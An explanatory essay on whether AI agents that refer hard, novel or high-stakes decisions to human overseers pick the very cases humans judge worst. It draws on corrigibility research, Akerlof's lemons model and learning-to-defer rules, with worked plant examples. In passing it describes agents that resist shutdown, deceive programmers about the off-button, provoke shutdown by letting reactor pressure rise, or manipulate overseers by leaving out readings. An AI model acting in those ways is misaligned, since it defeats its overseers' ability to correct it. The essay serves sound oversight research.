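# Adverse selection in what capable AI agents refer to human overseers

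## Agents that ask a human before acting

An AI agent chooses and carries out actions, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Developers can build an agent to stop before certain actions and ask a human what to do. This is one of the simplest proposals for keeping capable AI systems safe. How much protection it gives depends on which decisions the agent refers to the human and how well the human makes them.

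Suppose such an agent runs a chemical plant. It has read the sensors and set the valves and cooling for months without help. One night the pressure in a reactor starts to climb while the temperature stays flat, a combination found in neither the plant's records nor the agent's training data. If the pressure sensor has failed, the agent should carry on. If a side reaction is producing gas, it should dump the batch at once, which ruins the product but may keep the vessel from bursting. The agent sends the readings to the engineer on duty, asks her what to do, and does what she says.

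The engineer is the agent's overseer, the person or group whom the agent consults and whose decision it accepts. The agent makes a referral when it hands her the decision before acting. It did not refer the previous ten thousand valve adjustments, so it must have some test for which cases to refer, called its referral rule. For example, a rule might pick out readings unlike anything in the training data, or actions that nobody can reverse.

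*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, describes an uncertain agent's choice between acting, gathering more information and asking for help. The plant agent could read a second pressure gauge before it wakes anyone. Whether it should depends on how much time or effort the extra reading takes, whether the reading would settle the matter, and what happens if the agent is wrong. An agent may need to be more certain before an irreversible action than before a reversible one. The survey also notes that an agent that asks whenever its confidence drops is no longer autonomous. A plant that bought such an agent to save its engineers' time would gain little.

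Agents that ask for help predate today's language models. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites "ask for help" algorithms going back to 1997, which query a human or other expert when they are in some sense uncertain. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its coding agent Claude Code and its public programming interface. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than its users interrupted it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. On the programming interface, some form of human oversight covered 87 percent of the agents' tool calls (single uses of a piece of software) in simple tasks such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent in complex ones such as writing a compiler. The two findings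 come from different products, so they can't be combined to describe a typical user, but they suggest that oversight of harder work already depends considerably on the agent's own decision to stop and ask.

### Corrigibility, and why asking became part of it

AI safety researchers usually discuss such questions under the term corrigibility. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why this has to be designed for. An agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function U, a numerical score over outcomes, will usually achieve more of U if it stays switched on and keeps U as its goal. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and reprogramming, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

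Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to meet at least four requirements. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the damage. When it modifies itself or builds other agents, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it.

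Their model of the shutdown button shows why this is hard. The agent follows the ordinary utility function U_N if nobody presses the button, and a second function, U_S, if somebody does. U_S gives a high score, c_high, for shutting down and a lower one for carrying on, so the agent shuts down once someone presses the button. Before then, however, the agent can influence whether anyone presses it. If c_high is too low compared with what the agent expects from carrying on, it gains by preventing the press, for instance through deception. If c_high is too high, it gains by provoking the press, so an agent running a plant might let the pressure rise to frighten the engineer into switching the agent off. Setting c_high equal to the best score available without a press removes both incentives in the simplest version of the model, but in 2015 the researchers knew of no utility function that met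 all their requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version of itself, and reports corrigible behaviour in small simulated worlds and in language models given the goal through their prompts.

None of the four requirements obliges the agent to ask a human anything. An agent could satisfy all of them by running the plant for years without a question and shutting down promptly on command. The idea of asking comes from *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for AI alignment. The entry describes the intuitive core of corrigibility as an agent that sees itself, as its programmers do, as incomplete, possibly flawed and liable to miscalculate. Such an agent would consider it dangerous to take large, high-impact or strange new actions without asking first. If its own calculation gives a drastic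 action an enormous score, the calculation may be wrong, and the agent should check it with someone outside.

Asking before acting also matters because shutdown and reprogramming can only prevent future harm. If the plant agent vents a toxic gas over the neighbouring town, switching it off the next morning won't undo the damage. If it asks first, a human can correct it before the harm occurs. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), which proposes corrigibility as an AI system's only overriding goal, accordingly lists "beeping for advice" on irreversible or ambiguous decisions among the essential characteristics of corrigibility.

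In one of their examples, an agent finds a refrigerator door open and does not know whether the owner left it open on purpose. If closing it is a mistake, the owner can open it again and warm the food up later, but if leaving it open is a mistake, the food spoils. So the agent closes the door and then tells the owner. Waiting for an answer would have been the irreversible choice. The plant agent is in a similar position while the pressure keeps rising, so a sensible referral rule has to account for what happens while the human is thinking.

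An agent may also ask because its goal is ambiguous. Arbital's *Corrigibility* uses the story of an image classifier trained on photographs of tanks that happened to be darker than the photographs without tanks, so both "tank" and "low light" fit the data. A well-designed system would notice this and ask which one its user meant. The user is the authority on that question because it concerns their own intention, whereas the engineer has no such authority on the plant agent's question, which concerns the inside of a reactor. *The Oversight Game* (2025) makes a related distinction between working out what a human wants and deciding when to call on a human whose capacity for oversight is limited.

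A well-known line of work holds that an agent unsure of its own utility function will allow a human to intervene, because it treats the intervention as evidence about that function. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty alone is not enough to make an agent corrigible. They imagined an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction and unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. The agent would want to learn the answer, but it would still resist being switched off to stop it from drugging people. The mistake lies in the procedure the agent uses to turn evidence into goals, and the agent is not uncertain about that procedure.

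The researcher Paul Christiano took a more hopeful view in his own essay *Corrigibility* (2017). He used the word broadly, to cover AI systems that help people correct mistakes, stay informed, avoid unpleasant surprises and clarify their preferences. He argued that an agent built to follow its overseer's short-term preferences would turn itself off when told to, because the overseer prefers it, and that predicting this preference does not require a very accurate model of people. The disagreement matters here because it separates corrigibility from asking questions, which are easy to confuse. An agent can ask questions without being corrigible, or be corrigible and still ask too few. The plant agent, as described, asks honestly and obeys the answer.

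### Deference at the moment of decision and oversight in training

In decision-time deference, a human's answer settles the case before the agent acts, as when the engineer tells the agent to dump the batch. Training-time oversight instead uses human judgment to teach the agent how to behave. For example, engineers go through last month's decisions and mark the bad ones, and the developer retrains the agent on their marks. This can continue long after the agent has started work, but it improves only later behaviour and doesn't change the cases the engineers reviewed.

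Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* begins with three familiar arrangements for a system that trades assets, operates heavy machinery or makes war: it may run without supervision, do what a human tells it, or act while a human watches and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth. Each time the system wants to act, it consults a human with some very small probability, say 0.001 percent. Whether or not it consults the human, it predicts what the human would say and acts on that prediction. The human's real answer may arrive long after the decision, since it is used to train the predictor.

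At that rate a human looks at about one decision in 100,000, so oversight takes little human time. Christiano stresses that a person who reviews only a handful of cases a day can also spend hours on each, so a good prediction of their considered answer may be better than the hurried answer of someone on shift. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds a statistical guarantee. Because the system cannot tell in advance which decisions a human will review, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from those it meets, so good behaviour on the training cases implies good behaviour on the others.

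But the guarantee concerns behaviour over many cases. The strange pressure reading would almost certainly fall among the 99,999 decisions that nobody sees, and the predictor would have to predict the engineer's response without any close examples. If the prediction is bad, a later review may teach the system to do better next time. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the first mistake does.

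### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) made this dependence precise. It defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only mind the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers can then train the system on the decisions that actually come up, without having to foresee the difficult cases. When conditions change, the system may do badly until retraining corrects it, but the errors in the meantime do little harm because each one is small.

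The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the largest difference in value that any single decision can make, assuming that the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before new data can affect what the system does. Let T be the total number of decisions. The goal is then for the system to fall short of a perfectly aligned one by no more than

ρ · k · √T

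up to a constant factor. The total loss grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks as the system keeps working. Suppose that a badly chosen cooling setting wastes at most 20 dollars and that retraining takes effect after 50 decisions. Leaving the constant aside, the average loss is about one dollar per decision over a million decisions and about ten cents over a hundred million.

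In the bursting vessel example, where one wrong decision can cost 500 million dollars, the same formula puts ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, at 25 billion dollars. That is more than the plant is worth, so the bound permits losing the plant many times over. Christiano says the bound is meaningful only when ρk is small relative to everything at stake. He also assumes a perfect training objective and concedes that for neural networks the bound is a reasonable expectation but not proven. Low-stakes decisions can still cause harm. He describes a world in which each change is small but conditions deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" because nobody understands what the AI systems are doing.

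He divides the problem of alignment roughly into low stakes and the handling of catastrophes, and admits that he does not quite know how to formulate the catastrophes. Here, a high-stakes case is a decision in which a single error can do serious and irreversible harm. A low average error rate offers little reassurance in such cases. An agent that makes one decision a minute and errs once in 10,000 makes about one error a week, and the harm depends on which decision it gets wrong.

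Engineers can sometimes avoid high stakes by changing the setting in which an agent works. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI system doing research inside an AI company would be safe. The argument relies on continued training while the system is in use and on debate between AI systems, one of several methods for helping humans give accurate feedback on work they could not judge unaided. Because the argument allows for a certain rate of error, the research agent has to work where errors are tolerable. The paper places it in an offline datacentre that runs for perhaps twelve hours, sends back a report, and then returns to its starting state.

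Nobody can reset a chemical plant after a mistake. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that much of what agents do in ordinary offices is also hard to undo, such as deleting a record, sending a message or completing a payment. An early mistake of this kind also limits the corrections available at later steps. Where retraining comes too late, any protection has to come before the action, and referring the decision to a human is an obvious option. A developer whose engineers have limited time would let the agent set the cooling by itself and learn from its mistakes there, and would have it ask an engineer about decisions like the one about the pressure.

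The plant most needs the engineer to be right on those decisions. The theoretical case for letting a human overrule an agent also depends on the human's reliability. In reviewing that work, *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the agent must be able to treat the human's interventions as reasonably rational signals of what it should do, and that the case for deference weakens as the human becomes less reliable. But the agent referred this reading because it was strange, and the engineer has never seen it before either. The agent may even have studied more reactors than she has. If she is least reliable on the cases that reach her, her review may be a weak check on the agent.

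## The argument that referral selects the cases humans judge worst

The doubt about the engineer applies to any capable agent that asks for help with strange or dangerous cases. It rests on four premises:

1. The agent refers the cases that are hardest, newest and most consequential.
2. On those cases the overseer is less accurate than usual, and no more accurate than the agent.
3. The overseer's answer replaces the agent's.
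4. Referral adds safety only so far as the overseer judges the referred cases better than the agent would have.

The conclusion is that deference adds least where people rely on it most. Taken literally, the premises imply the stronger conclusion that if the overseer is no more accurate than the agent on the cases she receives, asking her takes time without improving accuracy.

### How well the premises hold

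Current guidance tells developers to refer the risky cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step in a long chain of actions, and recommends human decisions at points chosen for their risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It would also let developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, which would leave people with the kinds of case where the agent is still unproven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends human involvement where wrong decisions can do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare and policing, but warns that people often trust AI systems too much. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes laboratory agents that asked a researcher whether to stop a procedure or needed an expert to diagnose a physical fault.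 It suggests human involvement is often most valuable at such anomalies and decision points.

However, consequential cases are not always hard to judge. A bookkeeper can check a large payment to a familiar supplier as well as she checks a small one, even though neither she nor the agent can easily reverse it. The argument is strongest when the case is also unfamiliar. Even then, it assumes that the agent ignores how well the overseer is likely to judge the case, and some referral rules compare the overseer's likely performance with the agent's.

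The claim about human weakness is the most open to dispute. The strange pressure reading was as new to the engineer as to the agent, but she can walk over to the vessel and hear gas escaping, which the agent may have no sensor for. Whether humans and agents find the same cases hard is an empirical question, and a system's designers can easily assume the answer rather than test it.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested a system that sends a question to a human expert when a language model's written reasoning runs unusually long. On 500 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, one model's error rate fell from about 3 percent to below 1 percent when the system referred 7.5 percent of them. But that lower rate covers only the problems the model kept, and no expert took part because the researchers assumed that the human would answer every question perfectly.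 They acknowledge that the expert's error rate on the difficult questions is what matters. If human and model find the same questions difficult, the expert will do worse on the referred questions than she does on average, an effect they call "accuracy drag".

They also speculate that the opposite could happen. Many able mathematicians may do worse than a model on mechanical problems, because such problems bore them, and better on problems that need imagination. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on how people judge cases that AI finds hard. People saw a model's suggestions on questions where its confidence was low, and when a suggestion was wrong, they adopted it 61 percent of the time.

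The argument assumes that the overseer's answer replaces the agent's, which is a design choice. The choice matters because each may know something the other does not. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the machine and the human expert see different information. Whichever of them decides, the decision is right half the time, but a predictor that uses both pieces of information does strictly better. In an extreme version, the right action at the plant depends on whether two signals agree, and the agent can see only one of them and the engineer only the other. Either one alone can only guess, even though the two signals together determine the right action. Handing the decision to the engineer discards what the agent knows unless the engineer receives that information too.

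The remaining claim is that referral helps only when the overseer judges better than the agent. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether a business can safely deploy an agent, makes a closely related point. It argues that the share of cases an agent defers does not establish that a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves open what happens to those cases. If a company reports that its agent refers every tenth decision, customers learn how much work the reviewers have but not how well they decide. The claim is too strong if errors differ in severity, since an overseer who errs more often might still prevent the worst outcomes. Counting every error alike is still a useful starting point because it makes the effect of selection easy to see.

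### What a referral gains

For each case referred, the average gain is

gain from referral = E[overseer accuracy − agent accuracy | referred] − cost of asking

E stands for an average, and the words after the bar restrict it to the cases the agent refers. The cost must be in the same units as accuracy, so if waiting for an answer spoils two in every hundred referred decisions, the cost is 0.02.

The formula follows from comparing the same agent with and without referral. Let r be the share of cases it refers. Write a_kept for its accuracy on the cases it keeps, a_ref for its accuracy on the cases it would refer, and h_ref for the overseer's accuracy on those same cases. Before any cost of asking, the two arrangements have these accuracies:

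Agent alone: (1 − r) · a_kept + r · a_ref

Agent that refers: (1 − r) · a_kept + r · h_ref

The difference is r · (h_ref − a_ref), since the agent's performance on the cases it keeps cancels out. The overseer's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the result, because nobody asks her about them. Her average accuracy over all cases therefore matters only through her accuracy on the referred ones.

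Suppose a plant makes 1,000 decisions, 900 routine and 100 novel. The human is right on 95 percent of the routine decisions and 55 percent of the novel ones. The agent is right on 99 percent of the routine decisions and 70 percent of the novel ones. The table gives the number of correct decisions.

| | Human alone | Agent alone | Agent refers novel cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 900 routine decisions | 855 | 891 | 891 |
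| 100 novel decisions | 55 | 70 | 55 |
| All 1,000 decisions | 910 | 961 | 946 |

With referral, the plant makes 15 fewer correct decisions than it would if the agent decided every case, a loss of 0.15 per referral, not counting the engineer's time. The combined system still does better than the human alone, so a manager who compares the new arrangement with the old one would see correct decisions rise from 910 to 946. He would see the loss only if he also knew how the agent would have decided the novel cases.

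Part of that loss would be expected however the agent chose the cases, because this human is less accurate than the agent overall. If the agent referred 100 decisions at random, she would get 91 right on average and the agent would have got 96.1, a loss of about five. Referring the novel ones loses 15, so the choice of cases accounts for the other ten.

Improving the human's average may not help. If she made no mistakes on routine decisions, her score alone would rise from 910 to 955, but the agent that refers novel cases to her would still get 946. A different engineer, right on only 80 percent of routine decisions and 75 percent of novel ones, would get 795 working alone, and few plants would hire her on that record. As the agent's overseer, she would bring the total to 966, more than the agent achieves by itself. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that, in mathematics, an exam for choosing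 human experts should contain only the kind of problem the model is likely to refer, and that easier questions would make the exam worse.

If the two accuracies on novel cases are swapped, so that the human is right on 70 percent and the agent on 55 percent, the human alone gets 925 right, the agent alone 946, and the agent that refers 961. Referral now adds 15 correct decisions. Selection is now favourable, meaning that the human does better relative to the agent on the referred cases than on cases in general. The human is still less accurate than the agent overall, and much less accurate on novel decisions than on routine ones. The argument therefore requires that hard cases be hard for people relative to the agent, not just hard for people.

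This could easily be missed in the plant's records, because the agent and the engineer decided different cases. The records would show the agent right on 99 percent of its decisions and the engineer right on 70 percent of hers, and somebody might propose to stop asking her. Zellinger and Thomson mention a similar problem in hospitals, where the sickest patients receive the strongest medicine, so a naive comparison suggests that the medicine kills them. To learn how much referral helps, the plant would have to find out what the agent would have done on the cases it referred.

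The overseer's accuracy on referred cases can also depend on how the agent selects them. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) examined learning to defer, in which a system is trained to decide which cases to hand to a human. When the deferred cases came mostly from one class, participants in a user study were less accurate on that class. An exploratory analysis suggested that after a long run of identical answers, participants became more likely to switch to a wrong one. A developer therefore cannot measure the human's accuracy under one referral rule and assume it will be the same under another.

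### Adverse selection in Akerlof's sense

Economists use the term "adverse selection" for what happens when a better-informed party chooses what another party receives. Akerlof (1970) explained it through used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. An owner who has driven a car for some time has a good idea whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is attractive to owners of lemons but too low for owners of good cars, so the cars on sale are worse on average than the cars on the road.

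His model shows that this can stop trade entirely. Suppose the quality x of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every sale would then benefit both sides at a suitable price. But at a price p (no higher than 2), owners offer only the cars whose quality is at most p, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer can expect a car worth 1.5 · p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price, so no car sells at any price. If owners and buyers had the same information, trade would take place, even if neither could tell a good car from a bad one. The cars are the same in both cases, so it is the owners' extra knowledge that prevents trade.

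Akerlof took the term "adverse selection" from insurance. People over 65 can judge their own health better than an insurer can, and as the premium rises, those who still want the policy are increasingly the ones who expect to need it. A textbook he quotes attributes the problem to the customer's freedom to decide whether to buy, which plan to choose, and whether to keep the policy. In general, adverse selection occurs when a party that knows more about the individual items decides which ones reach the other party, and the other party ends up with a worse set than the average suggests.

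The plant example fits this definition fairly well. The agent knows that a reading is unlike its training data before the engineer sees it, and the referral rule uses that knowledge to choose what reaches her. She is right on 91 percent of all decisions but only 55 percent of those she receives. Akerlof begins with markets where buyers judge goods by some overall statistic. A developer who expects the engineer to be right on 91 percent of referred cases makes the same kind of mistake as a buyer who pays the average price.

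The analogy is looser in other respects. A car owner profits from selling a lemon, whereas the agent gains nothing by sending the engineer a hard case. Its developers wrote the referral rule, probably with safety in mind, and can rewrite it without changing anyone's incentives. The agent can also pass on what it knows, while a seller has reason to call his car good whether or not it is. A lemon is a bad car for any buyer, but a case that is hard for the agent may be easy for the engineer, so selection in referral can be favourable. In Akerlof's model the market collapses, which alerts people to the problem. Referral has no price and no buyers who can stop buying, so the engineer may go on answering questions for years, with the plant counting her answers as a safeguard, before anyone notices a problem.

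Three related problems need different remedies. The first is a harder mix of cases. Suppose a heatwave makes every reading at the plant more confusing, and the engineer and the agent each become 20 percentage points less accurate on every kind of decision. More decisions go wrong, but nobody has selected the cases, and the gap in accuracy between them is unchanged, so asking the engineer is as useful as it was before.

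Moral hazard occurs when someone takes less care because another party will bear the loss, as when an insured driver parks on a worse street. Akerlof distinguishes it from adverse selection in a footnote, noting that the economist Kenneth Arrow had emphasised moral hazard in medical insurance and that some people use the term broadly enough to include adverse selection. At the plant, a developer might test the agent less thoroughly because an engineer will review the difficult decisions. The agent would then be less reliable, even if the same cases reached the engineer. Both problems can occur together, but a better referral rule would do little about a developer's carelessness.

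Manipulation requires an agent that tries to get a particular answer, for example by leaving out the reading that counts against its plan or by referring only the cases on which it expects the engineer to agree. Akerlof likewise discusses dishonest sellers separately, and argues that the cost of dishonesty includes both the loss to those who are cheated and the honest business it drives away. The argument about referral applies even when the agent is honest. The plant agent in the example is honest, and the plant still loses 15 correct decisions.

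### What an overseer can infer from being asked

The engineer can learn something from the fact that the agent has asked her. Suppose that, in the plant's records, 90 of every 100 pressure anomalies were sensor faults and ten were gas. The agent recognises 85 of the sensor faults and two of the gas cases, handles those itself, and refers the other 13, of which five are sensor faults and eight are gas. If the engineer relies on the records, she will answer "sensor fault" each time and be right in five of the 13 cases, but if she takes the agent's sorting into account, she will answer "gas" and be right in eight.

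Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, studied this kind of reasoning in elections. In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if its cost is low. At least one voter knows the cost. The others think there is a 90 percent chance that it is high, so they lean towards the status quo. But if all the uninformed vote that way, one of their votes can change the result only when an informed voter has chosen the alternative, which happens only when the cost is low. An uninformed vote for the status quo therefore matters only when it is wrong. The uninformed can't all sensibly switch to the alternative either, because each would then prefer to vote for the status quo. They do best to abstain and leave the decision to those who know, even though voting is no burden and they are fairly sure which option is better.

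Feddersen and Pesendorfer compare this with the winner's curse in auctions. Several companies estimate the value of an oil lease, and the one with the highest estimate wins. By winning, it learns that everyone else thought the lease was worth less, so it has probably paid too much. A sensible bidder asks what must be true if its bid is the highest, and bids lower. Similarly, a voter should ask what must be true if her vote decides the election, and an overseer should ask what must be true of a case if the agent couldn't settle it alone.

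People seem partly able to reason this way. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports an experiment in which participants voted as if they were aware of the curse and adjusted for it, though not completely. Their task was much simpler than running a reactor, and they knew its rules. The engineer can make the inference only if she knows roughly which cases the agent handles by itself.

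The recommendation to abstain is harder to apply to human oversight. In the model, uninformed independent voters can safely leave the decision to informed independents, who want the same outcome and always vote correctly. An engineer who doubts her judgment could similarly hand the novel cases back to the agent, and in the 1,000-decision example this would restore the total to 961, apart from the time lost. But one reason to consult her is that the agent may have miscalculated or be pursuing the wrong goal. The election model also contains partisans, who vote for the same candidate whatever the facts, and nobody would abstain to let them decide. Whether she should hand a case back depends on which the agent resembles, the informed independent or the partisan, and she may have no way of telling.

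### Organisations that send exceptions upward

Companies have long sent their hardest problems to a small number of people, and this often works well. Garicano (2000) explains why in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*. When it is hard to match each problem with someone who can solve it, production workers learn to handle the common or easy problems, and specialists take the exceptional ones without spending time on routine work. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions".

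*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a model of this kind. Problems vary in difficulty from 0 to 1, and a worker with knowledge z solves every problem no harder than z and refers the rest to a "solver". If the worker's knowledge is 0.6 and the solver's is 0.9, the solver receives only problems above 0.6 and solves those up to 0.9, which is 75 percent of what reaches her. She would solve 90 percent of problems drawn at random. The workers have screened out only problems she could have solved, so the problems they refer to her are harder than average. Referring them is still worthwhile, because the workers would have solved none of them. If a question takes a tenth of her time, she can support 25 workers with one problem each, and together they solve 22.5 problems instead of the 15 the workers would solve alone.

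If the solver's knowledge is 0.5, she can solve none of the problems that reach her. No two-layer firm in the model hires a solver who knows less than its workers. When advanced AI enters the model, the least knowledgeable humans start taking their problems to the AI. A capable agent that refers its hardest cases to a less knowledgeable human sends them in the opposite direction. Garicano's reason for sending exceptions upward therefore does not support this arrangement, and anyone who defends it needs another reason, such as distrust of the agent's goals.

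*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models a human and a machine with two kinds of knowledge, where the machine is ahead in one and the human in the other. The machine tries each problem first and refers the ones it fails to solve. The proportions used in the proof amount to the following for 1,000 problems: both can solve 100, only the machine can solve 300, only the human can solve 200, and neither can solve 400. The machine therefore refers 600 problems, and the human solves 200 of them, or 33 percent. She would solve only 30 percent of problems drawn at random. Her success rate is higher on the referred problems because the machine has removed 300 problems that she could not have solved and only 100 that she could.

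In their model, a hierarchy is useful only if the human's success rate on problems the AI has failed exceeds her success rate overall. The gain formula leaves out her overall rate, but it matters here because each referral takes time she could have spent on a fresh problem, with a 30 percent chance of solving it. She solves 33 percent of the referred problems and the AI solves none, so the gain is 0.33 − 0 − 0.30, or about 0.03 per referral. If an overseer would otherwise be idle, her overall rate doesn't affect the gain.

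Making the machine more capable can raise or lower the share of referred problems that the human solves. Suppose the machine learns to solve 200 of the problems that neither could solve and 50 of those that only she could. It now refers 350, and she solves 150 of them, or 43 percent. If it instead learns to solve 50 of the problems that neither could solve and 150 of those that only she could, it refers 400 and she solves 50, or 12.5 percent. So a developer who upgrades an agent cannot assume that its overseer remains as useful, even if her abilities have not changed.

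In this model the machine has to try a problem and fail before it knows that it can't solve it, and the failed attempt does no damage. The plant agent can't open a valve to find out whether it is the wrong one, so it has to predict which decisions it would get wrong and refer those. Some of its predictions will be mistaken, which is why the 100 novel decisions included 70 that the agent would have made correctly, and why the choice of referral rule matters so much.

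## How the referral rule decides which cases reach the human

Before the plant agent acts on a case, it can estimate how likely its own answer is to be right, how likely the engineer's is, how unfamiliar the reading is, and how serious a mistake would be. A referral rule can use any of these estimates, and the choice determines whether the engineer receives the hardest, newest and most consequential cases, as assumed in the argument.

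### Four referral rules

For a case x, let a(x) be the probability that the agent's best answer is right, and h(x) the probability that the overseer's is.

The oldest rule uses only a(x). In 1970 Chow studied how a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can trade accuracy against the share of inputs it declines to answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, sum up this approach in one line: if declining has a constant cost c, answer only when at least 1 − c confident. As a referral rule, this becomes

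refer if a(x) < 1 − c

The rule comes from comparing expected losses. If an error counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 − a(x) for answering and c for referring. When a human answers the referred cases, c has to include both the time she spends and the chance that she is wrong. Because c is constant, the rule treats her as equally reliable on every case.

Learning to defer drops that assumption. Mozannar and Sontag work in a framework that Madras and colleagues published in 2018, in which the expert has her own expected loss on each case. If c now stands only for the cost of asking, the rule is

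refer if (1 − h(x)) + c < 1 − a(x), which is the same as h(x) − a(x) > c

When asking the overseer is free, the best rule is to refer a case whenever the overseer is more likely than the agent to get it right. No other rule that uses the same information makes fewer errors. If the overseer is equally likely to err on every case, this becomes Chow's rule, which refers a case when the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. A developer who sets that threshold from the overseer's average error rate makes the same mistake as a buyer in Akerlof's used-car market who judges the cars for sale by the average quality of all cars. The agent refers the cases it finds hard, and the overseer may do worse on those than on the average case.

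Mozannar and Sontag estimate where the expert does well by training on examples that contain the case, the right answer and the expert's answer. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the system for giving the right answer and, on examples the expert got right, for deferring as well. The system can also specialise. In one of their examples, the data fall into two groups and the classifier is too simple to fit both. Trained alone, it learns a compromise that probably suits neither group, but when trained with an expert who handles the larger group perfectly, it can defer to her on that group and learn the smaller one.

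The other two rules don't estimate anybody's accuracy. Let n(x) measure how far a case lies from anything in the training data, and let L(x) be the loss if the decision is wrong. With thresholds n₀ and L₀ that the developer chooses, the rules are

refer if n(x) > n₀

refer if L(x) > L₀

The official guidance that recommends human decisions at risky or irreversible steps amounts to the stakes rule. (Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst outcomes it finds plausible, has a query rule of its own.)

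### The rules applied to five kinds of case

Suppose the plant has 100 decisions of each kind below. The agent has exact values for both accuracies, and each referral carries a penalty of 0.05, or five correct decisions per hundred referrals.

| Kind of case | Agent right | Engineer right | Novel | High stakes |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Routine cooling setting | 99 | 95 | no | no |
| Handwritten maintenance note | 70 | 90 | no | no |
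| Familiar leak alarm | 97 | 95 | no | yes |
| New catalyst | 90 | 65 | yes | no |
| Strange pressure reading | 70 | 55 | yes | yes |

The engineer is right on 80 percent of these decisions, so Chow's constant is 0.25 (0.20 for her average error plus 0.05 for asking), and the agent refers any decision it is less than 75 percent sure of. The next table leaves out the 0.05 for asking.

| Rule | Kinds referred | Agent would get right | Engineer gets right | Change per 100 referrals | Correct out of 500 |
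|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No referral | none | – | – | – | 426 |
| Low confidence | notes, pressure readings | 140 of 200 | 145 of 200 | +2.5 | 431 |
| Comparison | notes | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | +20 | 446 |
| Novelty | catalysts, pressure readings | 160 of 200 | 120 of 200 | −20 | 386 |
| High stakes | alarms, pressure readings | 167 of 200 | 150 of 200 | −8.5 | 409 |

Random referrals would lose 5.2 correct decisions per hundred, and a rule selects adversely if it loses more than that. The novelty rule clearly does, but the stakes rule does so only mildly because the engineer is nearly as good as the agent on leak alarms.

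The agent is equally unsure of the handwritten notes and the pressure readings, so the confidence rule refers both to the engineer. The engineer gains 20 correct decisions on the notes and loses 15 on the readings. The rule looks harmless here only because these effects nearly cancel. If the plant replaced its paper logbook with typed entries that the agent reads perfectly, the rule would refer only the pressure readings, and selection would become adverse without any change to the rule or the engineer.

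High stakes make the choice more important, but they don't make the engineer more accurate. If a wrong response to a pressure reading costs $1 million, referring the reading to her raises the expected loss by $150,000, assuming her errors do as much harm as the agent's. These numbers are invented, and the result for the novelty rule could reverse with a different engineer.

### The objection that a competent agent would choose well

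Under the comparison rule, adverse selection might correct itself. The agent refers a case only when h(x) − a(x) > c, so if its estimates are correct, every referral is worthwhile. An agent capable enough to beat the engineer at most tasks should also be able to tell where she does better. It would send her the notes and handle the pressure readings itself. On this view, adverse selection comes from crude referral rules that better agents will not need.

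Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* that an agent should decide whether to ask a human or a tool for support based on whether the support would improve its answer, rather than on its confidence in that answer. For an agent that should ask as rarely as possible while missing no more than a set share of the cases where support would have helped, the best policy is to ask whenever the probability of improvement exceeds a threshold. In tests on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, a learned version of this policy asked considerably less often than the language model did when it decided for itself, and missed a similar or lower share of the cases where support would have helped.

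These results show that an agent can learn when support is useful, at least on tasks with plenty of feedback. In novel cases, the agent has to estimate h(x) from the engineer's past answers to similar cases, but there are no recorded answers for a reading that has never occurred. Even when a strange reading recurs, evidence builds up slowly. Estimating her accuracy to within 15 percentage points, which is the whole gap between her and the agent on pressure readings, takes about 43 cases with known outcomes. Mozannar and Sontag also mention that the expert may have information the system cannot see. If the engineer can hear gas escaping on some nights and not on others, the agent has to guess how much she knows on a given night.

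Developers can sometimes produce the missing evidence by experiment. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) removes pieces of information from office and software tasks, runs agents on the incomplete tasks, and classifies each gap by whether it changes the outcome. Developers can repeat such a task many times without causing harm, which a plant cannot do with a real gas release.

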